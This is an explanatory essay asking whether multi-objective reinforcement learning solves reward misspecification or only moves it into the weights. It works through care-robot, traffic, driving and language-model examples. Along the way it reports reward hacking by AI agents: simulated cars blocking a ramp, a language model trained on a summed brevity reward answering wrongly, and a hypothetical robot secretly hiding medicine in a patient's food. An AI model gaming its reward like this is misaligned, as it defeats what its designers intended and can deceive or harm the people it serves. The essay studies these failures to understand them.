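# Does combining several objectives solve reward specification or only move the problem?

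## Reward specification with one objective and with several

Reward specification means writing down the signal that an AI agent learns to maximise, so that maximising it produces the behaviour its designers want. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical feedback and changes its behaviour to get more of it. In the standard set-up, the feedback at each step is a single number. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several, one for each thing the designers care about. For example, a dam controller gets separate scores for power output, irrigation and flood risk.

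Keeping the scores separate means designers don't have to combine them into one number at the start. Critics reply that someone must still decide how much flood risk to accept for each extra megawatt. They argue that designers can make the same mistake in the weights, thresholds or other rule that combines the scores as they could in a single reward function, in which case the multi-objective method has only moved the problem.

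Developers of large language models now face the same question. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice. A verifier checks whether an answer is correct, a second signal scores its format, length or style, and the developers combine the two into a single number that the training algorithm uses. They tune the rule for combining them for each project, assuming that some choice will work.

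### A single reward and how it goes wrong

A *policy* is an agent's complete rule of behaviour. For every situation it fixes an action, or a probability for each available action. A *reward* is the number the agent receives after a step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the first step and another at the third give a return of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over random outcomes.

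The agent optimises total reward, and people who write rewards tend to lose sight of that. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it became thirsty at random with probability 0.1 per step. Its score was the number of steps, out of 200, that it spent fed. The reward function consisted of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, yet 53% of the experts wrote one whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. Booth and colleagues trace much of the trouble to a habit of rating each situation by how good it looks on its own, although the algorithm adds the ratings up. For example, if a step spent hungry but not thirsty earns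 at least as much reward as a step spent fed, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink until time runs out.

Non-experts may have some skill at specifying rewards. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found that people without AI training wrote reward functions about as accurately as they stated goals, which surprised the researchers. However, the tasks were simple and involved no chance, and comparing the two ways of instructing a machine does not show that either is reliable.

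Designers mostly set rewards by trial and error. Of 24 experts surveyed by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the process for the dam. An engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a positive reward for power and a smaller penalty for missed irrigation, then repeatedly trains the agent and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. Doubling the reward for power may not double the power produced, because policies change in uneven jumps. The engineer also ends up deciding how a region should use its water, which is a decision for a government.

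*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the specified reward and what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it more precisely, calling a reward misspecified if it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that exploits the mismatch, scoring well on the specified reward but badly on what the designers wanted.

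### Several rewards, kept apart

A *vector reward* is a list of separate reward numbers, one for each objective. The return becomes a list as well, and so does its expected value. For a policy π and d objectives, the *value vector* is

V(π) = (V₁(π), V₂(π), …, V_d(π)),

where each entry is the total expected reward that π earns on one objective.

Keeping the objectives separate gives more information, but there may no longer be a best policy. Any two single numbers can be ordered, but one policy can be ahead on power and behind on flood risk, and the two lists of values alone do not settle which is better. They still allow a weaker comparison, in which one policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no available alternative dominates is *Pareto-optimal*, and the value vectors of all such policies make up the *Pareto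 front*. Hayes and colleagues use these definitions, as do newer technical papers such as *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026).

*Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) discusses the example of a care robot that must balance a patient's compliance with treatment against the patient's autonomy. The paper shows the options only in a chart, so the numbers here are illustrative. Higher is better in both columns.

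| Action | Compliance with treatment | Patient autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| a3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| a4 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| a5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| a2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Action a1 secures the full treatment but gives the patient no say. Action a2 leaves the patient entirely free but halves compliance. Compliance falls and autonomy rises with each row down the table, so in any pair of actions, each is better on one objective. No action therefore dominates another, and all five lie on the Pareto front. An extra action worth (0.70, 0.30) would not lie on the front, because a4 is better on both objectives.

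The robot makes one decision with a known outcome, so each pair in the table is also a value vector. It picks a single action and does not randomise. This restriction matters because tossing a fair coin between a1 and a2 would average (0.75, 0.50), which dominates a4, and suitably weighted coins would give averages that dominate a3 and a5 too. Hayes and colleagues note that randomised policies can be strictly better in multi-objective problems, but also that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. A better average also does little for a patient whom the robot overrules today.

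Vamplew and colleagues (2018) observed that the ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks proposed for constraining AI systems all require decisions to take account of factors that may conflict. They argued that such a framework can be written as a utility function, but that the usual method, maximising the expected value of a single utility, gives too little support for decisions of this kind. They proposed keeping the utilities in a vector and selecting actions with a non-linear rule. Some of the same researchers were more cautious in a later overview (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*), where they wrote that making each aspect of alignment a separate objective may help to produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward.

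### Where the combination rule acts

To choose among a1 to a5, the robot or its owner needs a *combination rule*, which is any rule that ranks value vectors. The literature also calls it a scalarization function or a utility function. The simplest kind multiplies each objective's value by a *weight*, which sets how much one unit of that objective counts, and adds up the results. Equal weights of 0.5 put a2 on top with a score of 0.75. For the same patient and robot, weights of 0.8 for compliance and 0.2 for autonomy put a1 on top with 0.80. Other rules set a *threshold*, a level that one objective must reach before the agent maximises another, or a *priority order*, in which a lower objective only breaks ties on the higher ones.

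Designers can apply such a rule before learning starts, merging the reward vector into one number so that the agent becomes an ordinary single-objective learner. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the typical approach when developers optimise a language model on several reward dimensions. With a weighted sum, merging the rewards first doesn't change a run's score, because adding up the weighted rewards step by step gives the same answer as weighting the totals. Other rules can give a different score when applied at each step. Suppose a rule scores a run by the lower of its two totals, and a run of two steps earns (1, 0) and then (0, 1). The totals are (1, 1), so the score is 1. Applied at each step, the same rule gives 0 and 0, which add up to 0. This is why Vamplew and colleagues stress in their 2024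 overview that a non-linear rule has to act on accumulated returns.

The agent can also learn a separate forecast for each objective and apply the rule to those forecasts each time it chooses an action. The 2018 proposal, with its vector utilities and non-linear action selection, works this way. Somebody has still fixed the rule in advance, but the separate forecasts can still be inspected.

The third possibility is to choose a tradeoff after the agent has learned a set of policies that cover different tradeoffs. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two versions. In one, the rule for combining the objectives becomes explicit later, as when the objectives are quantities of goods and the market reveals their prices. In the other, people look at the learned policies and pick one, and the rule stays implicit in their decision. Critics hold that this choice still implies a tradeoff. Other systems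 take the preference as an input at the time of use, and *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) examines this design.

For non-linear rules, it also matters whether the rule applies to averages or to single runs. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, arriving late on some days is fine as long as the average is good, so the rule can rank average journeys. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter should score each journey first and then average the scores. The two procedures can favour quite different policies. They always agree for a weighted sum, and they also agree for the care robot, which faces a single decision that doesn't involve chance.

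### Flawed objectives, missing objectives and wrong tradeoffs

Misspecification covers several different mistakes, and a vector reward does not bear on all of them in the same way.

An objective can be *flawed*, meaning that it measures the wrong thing. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars merging onto a highway. The real aim was a short average commute, but the specified reward used average velocity instead. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. This raised average velocity, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but it also raised the average commute, because the people in the stopped car were stuck. A care robot's objective would have the same kind of flaw if it measured compliance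 by counting empty pill cups. Adding a separate score for autonomy would not make that count a better measure of compliance.

An objective can also be missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, compare this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold without excluding his food. They model a world with limited resources in which a person cares about more attributes than the agent's reward includes. If the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled.

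Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The designer values the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The best allocation gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the reward includes only revenue and engagement, and zero is the lowest level, the optimiser gives about 7.07 to each of those and nothing to the others, for a total of about 14.1. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under certain conditions, which include enough room for the omitted attributes to fall.

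Multi-objective systems are open to this error too, since a list of objectives can be incomplete. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller with a single objective for pollution across part of a city. People notice high levels around a school only when they look at a map of the results, and they then split the objective in two. They find the gap from the results rather than from the list of objectives, but they can then fill it by adding an objective.

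With a *wrong tradeoff*, the right objectives are all present and soundly measured, and the rule gives them the wrong relative importance. This is the error that the critics have in mind when they say that specification problems return in the weights. Pan and colleagues call one form of it misweighting, and their traffic example is a reward that counts both commute time and acceleration but penalises acceleration too little, so that carbon emissions come out too cheap. (Their own classification has no separate class for missing objectives. A pandemic simulation that left out political cost appears there as a case of using different measures for the same concept.)

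Their results give a first hint of how much such errors matter. Of the nine misspecified rewards they built, four had only the weights wrong. As the agents' networks grew, the true reward dropped in one of those four cases and in four of the other five. Wrong weights look less harmful by this count, but nine hand-made cases in four simulators are too few to support a firm ranking, and the experimenters chose how wrong the weights were. In the Atari game Riverraid, where the specified reward put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did.

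A wrong tradeoff is also easy to confuse with a wrong forecast. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that smashes a vase because swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner might think the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, in which case the forecast is at fault and the specification may be fine. Or the owner might accept the estimate but think the robot should have risked a harmless bump to save the vase, in which case the combination rule is at fault. A robot with one merged score could report only that swerving was worse by some amount, so the owner could not tell whether the forecast or the rule was wrong.

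Rewards that are sound separately can fail when added together, as a recent experiment with language models shows. Li and colleagues trained a small model on the sum of a reward for correct answers and a reward for answers under 200 tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). When asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, a model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. The model trained on the sum answered only "1", in eight tokens. Brevity was a reasonable goal and the token count measured it accurately, but the sum rewarded a short wrong answer as much as a long right one.

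## Why choosing a policy implies a tradeoff

The objection that multi-objective methods only move the problem combines three claims:

1. Anyone who settles on one policy accepts some tradeoff between the objectives, even if nobody writes it down.
2. That tradeoff can be wrong.
3. Keeping the objectives separate therefore gains nothing.

A tradeoff is nearly always present and can be wrong, but that alone doesn't show that keeping objectives separate has no benefit. Critics would also have to show that people make errors as common, as serious and as hard to correct when they choose tradeoffs as when they write a single reward.

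### Who makes which claim

Much of the argument goes back to *Reward is Enough* (2021), in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence, natural or artificial. They took the reward to be a single number and wrote that such a signal "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They regarded multi-objective learning as a specialised case whose solutions usually don't generalise. These claims concern what a single number can represent, not whether people would choose the weights well. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues complained that the earlier paper gave no guidance on which reward would suit an AI system meant to serve human interests.

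Sutton had put it more strongly in conversation. In the forum post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that he told them after their 2015 talk that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". This is his opponents' recollection of one remark, so it is weak evidence of what he thought. If he meant that every decision ends with one option ranked above the others, multi-objective researchers would agree with him.

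The reduction to a single objective was put more precisely in a discussion under another forum post, *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert. A reader proposed calling V the vector of values and S the function that combines them, and asked whether the agent wasn't then doing normal single-objective reinforcement learning with S(V) as its objective. Ben Smith replied that in his group's work, the agent learns a separate value for each objective and combines them when it selects an action. He thought the name was a matter of semantics, but he would have accepted the reader's description only if the objectives had been combined in the reward. The reader still saw two advantages in separate objectives that a single objective function could not offer: people can inspect V, and they can change S while the system is running.

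A commenter on the post by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley came closer to saying that nothing is gained. The commenter didn't see why multi-objective learning was particularly interesting, and asked for a use of it that was not an obvious consequence of splitting the reward into several channels. One of the three replied that a single reward covering everything alignment requires is very hard to specify, and that an agent given one may be unable to learn the best tradeoff and would adapt poorly when people's values changed. The commenter could have accepted all of this and still called it obvious, but these would still be benefits.

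Supporters of multi-objective methods accept that specifying rewards remains difficult. Smith and colleagues write that "setting some kind of relative scale between objectives is unavoidable", and they list preventing one objective from dominating the rest as an unsolved problem. In their response to Silver, Vamplew and colleagues say that we cannot expect the people who specify rewards to get them right, especially on the first attempt. The disagreement is over whether separate objectives still help.

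### Weights implied by a choice

No tradeoff is needed when one option is best on every objective. If the care robot had an action worth (1.00, 1.00), nobody would have to weigh compliance against autonomy. None of the actions a1 to a5 is best on both, so choosing any of them gives up some compliance or some autonomy that another would have provided.

Declining to choose does not avoid a tradeoff. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, product damage and production. The system might try to reach a responsible person and, failing that, shut down safely. A shutdown protects the parrot but stops production, so it is also a tradeoff. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has no time even for that and has to act at once, leaving the review until later.

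When designers can mix policies at random, they can describe every such choice by a set of weights. Suppose they draw a policy at the start of each run, taking π₁ with probability p and π₂ otherwise. The expected values are then

pV(π₁) + (1 − p)V(π₂),

which lies on the straight line between the two value vectors. The set C of achievable value vectors therefore contains the whole line between any two of its members. Mathematicians call such a set convex.

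Now take any Pareto-optimal vector v* in C, and let D be the set of all vectors that are higher than v* on every objective. Nothing in D is achievable, because it would dominate v*. D is convex as well, and by a standard theorem a straight line separates any two convex sets that do not overlap. (With three objectives it is a plane, and with more it is the equivalent in higher dimensions.) The slope of the line gives a list of weights w such that

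w·x ≥ w·c for every x in D and every c in C,

where w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. No weight can be negative. D contains vectors with entries as high as one likes, and a negative weight would drag some of their sums below those of achievable vectors. D also contains vectors as close to v* as one likes, so the weighted sum of v* must be at least as high as that of anything in C. In other words, v* is a best choice under the weights w, which are its *implied weights*. Some of them may be zero, although when the designers mix a finite list of policies they can always find a set in which every weight is positive.

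If the care robot could randomise, its Pareto front would be the straight line from a1 to a2. With a weight of 2/3 on compliance and 1/3 on autonomy, a1, a2 and every mixture of the two score 0.667, while a3, a4 and a5 score less. An owner who wanted the even mixture, worth (0.75, 0.50), could therefore choose these weights, and no other option would score higher. But training the robot with them might produce a1 or a2 instead, since both score the same as the mixture. So the weights a policy implies may not be enough to find it.

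### Choices that no weighted sum explains

The care robot of the running example does not randomise, and without mixing the argument fails. Let w be the weight on compliance and 1 − w the weight on autonomy. The five scores are:

- a1: w
- a3: 0.10 + 0.80w
- a4: 0.35 + 0.40w
- a5: 0.65 − 0.05w
- a2: 1 − 0.50w

Action a1 scores highest when w is above 2/3, and a2 scores highest when w is below 2/3. The other three actions never score highest, because any w low enough to put one of them ahead of a1 is too low to put it ahead of a2.

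| Action | Beats a1 if w is | Beats a2 if w is |
|---|---|---|
| a3 | below 0.500 | above 0.692 |
| a4 | below 0.583 | above 0.722 |
| a5 | below 0.619 | above 0.778 |

In a footnote to their response to Silver, Vamplew and colleagues make the general point that where the Pareto front curves inwards, it can contain optimal tradeoffs that do not maximise any linear weighting of the objectives. If one of those is the compromise people want, a designer who only adjusts the weights will never reach it.

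An owner who picks a4 has still made a tradeoff. Compared with a3, she gives up 0.15 of compliance to gain 0.25 of autonomy. Compared with a5, she turns down 0.30 of autonomy because she would lose another 0.15 of compliance. No fixed weight w on compliance is consistent with both decisions, since accepting the first exchange requires a w of at most 0.625 and refusing the second requires at least 0.667. Her choice is still reasonable. Perhaps the treatment works tolerably at 0.75 compliance and badly at 0.60, so losing compliance matters more when there is less of it.

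Other rules can represent her choice. A weighted Chebyshev rule starts from an ideal point made up of the best available score on each objective, here (1, 1). It multiplies an action's shortfall on each objective by a weight, then ranks actions by the larger of the two results, smallest first. For example, the weights could be 1/0.25 = 4 for compliance and 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54 for autonomy.

| Action | Weighted shortfall, compliance | Weighted shortfall, autonomy | Larger of the two |
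|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| a3 | 0.40 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| a4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a5 | 1.60 | 0.54 | 1.60 |
| a2 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Action a4 wins, and the same method works for any Pareto-optimal policy that falls short of the ideal on every objective. Setting each weight to 1 divided by the policy's shortfall on that objective gives the policy a score of 1. Another policy could score 1 or less only if it were at least as good on every objective. It would then either dominate the first policy, which Pareto optimality rules out, or have the same value vector. Actions a1 and a2 already reach the ideal on one objective, so for them the ideal point has to be moved slightly, for example to (1.01, 1.01), to avoid dividing by zero.

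So even without mixing, for each Pareto-optimal policy, some combination rule ranks it highest. But this guarantees very little, because a rule that gives 1 to the owner's choice and 0 to everything else would also rank that choice highest, and it wouldn't help with the next decision.

Priority orders also produce tradeoffs, but with no finite exchange rate. Among these five actions, a priority order with compliance first selects a1, and so does a weighted sum with any w above 2/3. The two rules can disagree when options are closer in compliance. Suppose a weighted sum counts compliance 1,000 times as much as autonomy, and the options are (0.8000, 0) and (0.7995, 1). Their weighted sums are 800 and 800.5, so this rule selects the second option, while the priority order selects the first. With a larger multiplier, the rules still disagree if the gap in compliance is small enough.

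Vamplew and colleagues go further and say that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. This is true if compliance and autonomy can take any value between 0 and 1. At each level of compliance, the score would have to be higher at autonomy 1 than at autonomy 0, so the two scores would mark the ends of an interval. The intervals for different levels could not overlap, because a policy with higher compliance must always score higher. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of compliance than there are fractions. A scalar can represent the order for a finite list of policies, because we can rank the policies and use each one's rank as its score.

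### Ordinary reinforcement learning on S(V)

The forum reader's description is accurate for a weighted sum. Designers can combine the rewards into one number at every step without changing a run's score, then use any standard single-objective algorithm. With other rules for combining objectives, an agent may need more information than a standard single-objective learner needs.

Vamplew and Foale (2026) give a small example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. An agent's first step earns it (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and always leads to the same situation. There it chooses between two final actions, one worth (4, 0) and the other worth (0, 4). Each run's score is the lower of its two reward totals. An agent that remembers its first reward can choose the action that rewards the other objective, so it totals (4, 4)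 and scores 4 every time. An agent that sees only its present situation chooses wrongly half the time and scores 0 in those runs, so it averages 2.

The usual remedy is to add the rewards received so far to the agent's description of its situation, making what is called an augmented state. Vamplew and Foale noticed that such an agent then needs its reward signal even after it has stopped learning. Engineers often measure a robot's reward during training with equipment such as thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers. With a single reward, they can remove this equipment after training, but an agent whose decisions depend on accumulated rewards could not follow its policy without it.

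A learned model can replace the missing reward signal, although this may change which policy is best. In an extended version of the example, the agent can also take a safe route that always ends with (3, 3). If the agent can see its rewards, the risky route is better, with a score of 4 against 3. A reward model trained on past runs would output the average first reward, (2, 2), so the agent would have to guess its last action. The risky route would then average 2, and the safe one would be better. Vamplew and Foale recommend that designers who expect to lose the reward signal train the agent on the model's rewards from the start.

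These drawbacks affect any agent that uses such a rule, whatever its designers call it, so they are no argument for multi-objective learning. But they show that writing S(V) leaves out most of the engineering. In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues describe what happens when designers merge the objectives outside the agent with a rule that maximises one objective once another reaches a threshold. The score on the thresholded objective can reach the required level and later fall below it, so the designers can't calculate the reward until the run is over. The agent receives zero at every step before that, so it learns slowly. Vamplew and colleagues concede that slow learning does not contradict Silver's hypothesis, which does not cover efficiency.

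An agent that learns from rewards merged in this way is also limited to optimising the average score of its runs. The commuter with a flexible employer would instead want to score the average totals. In the example with two final actions, an agent that tosses a coin for its last action has average totals of (4, 4). The lower total is 4, which matches the agent with a memory, but the average of its scores over individual runs is 2. A designer who cares about long-run balance between the objectives would accept the coin toss, but could not express this preference by giving the agent one combined score per run.

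In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, which they define as a ranking of all policies, with ties allowed. They list functions of the expected returns on several objectives separately from the standard kind of reward, which depends only on the agent's latest step. Some formalisms on their list can express every ranking that the others can, but the researchers suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. Silver and his co-authors were right that a single number can represent many goals, but the standard algorithms may not be able to learn from it.

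### What a choice leaves open

An observer can usually infer only a range of weights from a single choice. For example, under the Chebyshev rule, each of the five actions is optimal for some ratio of the compliance weight to the autonomy weight.

| Action | Weighted sum: w on compliance | Chebyshev rule: compliance weight ÷ autonomy weight |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | above 0.667 | above 10 |
| a3 | never | 3.6 to 10 |
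| a4 | never | 1.625 to 3.6 |
| a5 | never | 0.7 to 1.625 |
| a2 | below 0.667 | below 0.7 |

The weights also can't be interpreted without knowing the rule for combining the objectives. The weights that selected a4 have a ratio of 2.6. In a weighted sum, the same ratio corresponds to w = 0.722 and selects a1, which gives the patient no autonomy.

The width of the range matters when the options change. Suppose an owner picks a1, and an observer who assumes a weighted sum infers that w is at least 2/3. A better robot then makes a new action available, worth (0.90, 0.40), which beats a1 if w is below 0.8. An owner with a w of 0.7 should switch, and one with a w of 0.9 should not. Both would have picked a1 before, so an engineer who recorded 0.7 as the owner's preference from that choice would have been guessing.

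Preferences may also depend on the situation. Vamplew and colleagues cite brain research in which a region that seems to record the value of options shows a higher value for food when the animal is hungry and for drink when it is thirsty. Even if the brain has something like a common currency, they write, the exchange rates change with context. An owner might likewise choose a1 when the patient has a serious infection and a2 when the medicine is a vitamin. The weights implied by one choice would then be wrong for the other decision, although neither choice was a mistake.

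A rule that ranks the right policy first may still rank the others badly. Under the Chebyshev weights that select a4, a3 comes second and a5 next to last. The owner may prefer a5 to a3, and would notice if training produced a3 instead of a4. Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings partly because training often fails to find the best policy, and a sound ranking is then a more useful guide than a correct first choice alone.

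An owner's choice among five actions can imply weights, but no algorithm has searched for the policy that scores highest under them. If an engineer trains on a reward that uses those weights, the algorithm will search a much larger set of policies, including some that nobody has thought of. Reward hacking happens in that search. Suppose the autonomy score counted only the times the robot overrode a refusal. A robot that hid the medicine in the patient's food would meet no refusals and could score (1.00, 1.00). The owner would probably reject this robot if she learned how it got that score, whatever weights her earlier choices implied.

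Choosing between policies protects the owner less than it may seem to. The policies on offer usually come from an optimiser too, and hidden medicine would outscore every honest action on the list under any positive weights. If she sees only the scores, she will pick it herself. People choosing between policies can catch a flawed objective only if they find out what the robot does to earn its scores.

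Even when a suitable rule exists, it can also be hard to write in advance. The Chebyshev weights 1/0.25 and 1/0.65 came from the shortfalls of a4, so whoever calculated them already knew that a4 was available and that the owner wanted it. Vamplew and colleagues similarly argue that one can interpret a squirrel's behaviour as maximising a reward called survival, but an engineer would still not know from this how to build a signal that makes a machine behave like a squirrel.

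In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues report that in their research on agents that avoid side effects, it was much harder and slower for some problems to tune a single-objective agent to behave safely than a multi-objective one. In their opinion, defining a vector of rewards and a utility function is also more intuitive than defining one complicated reward, and they expect this to reduce misspecification. This is plausible for the separate rewards, but the utility function may be just as hard to write as the weights it replaces. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the number of ways objectives can balance out grows exponentially as designers add more, so an agent with many objectives may be no easier to predict.

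Moving the problem to someone better able to solve it can still be useful. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property. Its engineers are probably neither ethicists nor lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the car once it is in use. If they write the combination rule themselves and nobody else examines it, they are guessing at the tradeoff, just as they would be with a single reward. With separate objectives, they could show the people responsible how each option performs on each objective and let them decide. Those people might choose better than the engineers, or they might misread the options and choose worse. Only experiments that compare the results can settle which.

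## What goes wrong when rewards are added with weights

A weighted sum can produce bad behaviour even if every objective in it is sound. Pan and colleagues tested four cases where only the weights were wrong, and larger networks lowered the true reward in just one of them. In that case, which used a traffic simulator, the training reward penalised lane changes too little, and the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

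This count may understate the damage, since a reward can also produce bad policies at every network size. For a separate test, one of the researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, leaving out unclear cases. Of 22 policies trained on the two misweighted traffic rewards, 16 were labelled problematic.

These policies were fairly easy to detect. Pan and colleagues compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and averaged the differences over a run. For the two misweighted traffic rewards, this score ranked a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one 81% and 89% of the time. It did so only 53% of the time for the reward that replaced commute time with velocity, and 45% for the pandemic reward that left out political cost. But a second detector, which used the range of the differences instead of the average,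 did about as well on those two rewards as on the misweighted ones, so wrong weights may not be easier to detect in general.

In the care robot example, a weighting error does no harm unless it changes which action the robot picks. Suppose the owner gives compliance and autonomy equal weights of 0.5, which makes a2 the best action, worth 0.75 to her. If an engineer sets the weight on compliance to 0.65, the robot still picks a2 and she loses nothing. At 0.67 it picks a1, which is worth only 0.50 to her, so she loses a third of the value.

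*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter test. It calls a pair of rewards *hackable* if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. By this test, the weight of 0.65 is already unsafe, because it puts a1 (0.650) above a5 (0.618) although the owner values them at 0.50 and 0.625. A training run that moved from a5 to a1 would look like progress. The paper also shows that if every randomised policy is available, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies alike or one is constant.

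With a limited set of policies, rough weights can be good enough. In one published example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. A reward that counts each room as 1 never ranks a worse combination above a better one. If the kitchen were worth 3, the same reward would rank cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, even though the attic and bedroom are worth 2.5 together.

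### Crash penalties in published driving rewards

The weights in these examples were deliberately wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined weights that researchers had intended to work. They reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and obtained enough detail on nine of the reward functions to calculate scores. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

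They then worked out how much crash risk each reward tolerates. Suppose a successful trip scores S, a crash scores −C and staying parked scores 0. Driving and parking are equally good if the probability p of a successful trip satisfies

pS − (1 − p)C = 0, so p/(1 − p) = C/S.

Driving is therefore only just worthwhile when the car completes C/S successful trips per crash. At that point, it covers (C/S + 0.5) × d kilometres per crash, where d is the length of a trip, because the crash happens halfway. For example, if the penalty for a crash is 100 times the reward for arriving and trips are 10 km long, driving is better than parking for any car that crashes less than once in 1,005 km. With the same trip length and a reward of 1, a designer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of about 100,000.

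None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' estimate. Even under the strictest reward, driving scored higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, which nearly all the publications used. However, a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

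The audit can't separate wrong weights from other faults. Collisions and progress were among the most common terms in these rewards, so the designers had considered safety. But 13 of the 19 publications also rewarded driving habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues studied ten rewards closely and found that each left out at least one thing they thought mattered. They judged the rewards rather than how the cars drove, and a poorly trained car might behave better or worse than its reward suggests.

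All eight research groups that described their design process had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. This may explain why the crash penalties were so low. With a high penalty, a car that still drives badly may learn that it should never move, and then it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalty needed to discourage crashes without stopping the car depends on how well it drives at the time. They suggest fixing the true penalty first, starting training with a lower one and raising it as the driving improves. (With a threshold, designers could set the permitted crash rate directly instead of working it out from a ratio.)

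The weight on crashes thus both represented how bad a crash is and kept the learning going. A value that suits one purpose may be wrong for the other, and the same conflict appears in recent work on language models.

### Correctness and brevity in a language model

Li and colleagues studied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models with rewards. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

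advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. When there are several rewards, the advantage formula normally uses the combined reward.

For their mathematical analysis, Li and colleagues reduced the situation to two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward is for correctness, for example, and the auxiliary one for brevity. The model has three strategies:

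- It can produce something useless, which earns neither reward.
- It can guess. This always earns the brevity reward, and the guess is correct with probability η.
- It can work through the problem. This earns both rewards with probability η, only the correctness reward with probability (1 − η)ρ, and otherwise nothing.

η is the chance that an answer is both short and correct, and ρ measures how reliably long working succeeds. If η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, working is correct 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, so the unweighted sum of the two rewards averages 1.01. Guessing is correct 10% of the time and always short, so its sum averages 1.10, which is 0.09 higher.

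The same thing happens under any *symmetric* rule, meaning one that gives the same result if the two rewards swap places. Let f(1,0) be the combined reward for a correct long answer and f(0,0) the reward for neither. The average advantage of guessing over working is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)),

which is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and one success earns more than none. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges on guessing from any starting point, including one where the model mostly works through problems. They require only that an extra success never lowers the combined reward. The proof follows the average update, so it leaves out the randomness of real training, and it treats the model as a choice among three fixed strategies.

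Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers want. If they value correctness at w_P and brevity at w_A, working is better exactly when ρw_P is greater than w_A. With w_P = 0.9 and w_A = 0.1, working in the example is worth 0.83 and guessing 0.19. If the designers valued the two equally, the result would not be a failure, at least in this model.

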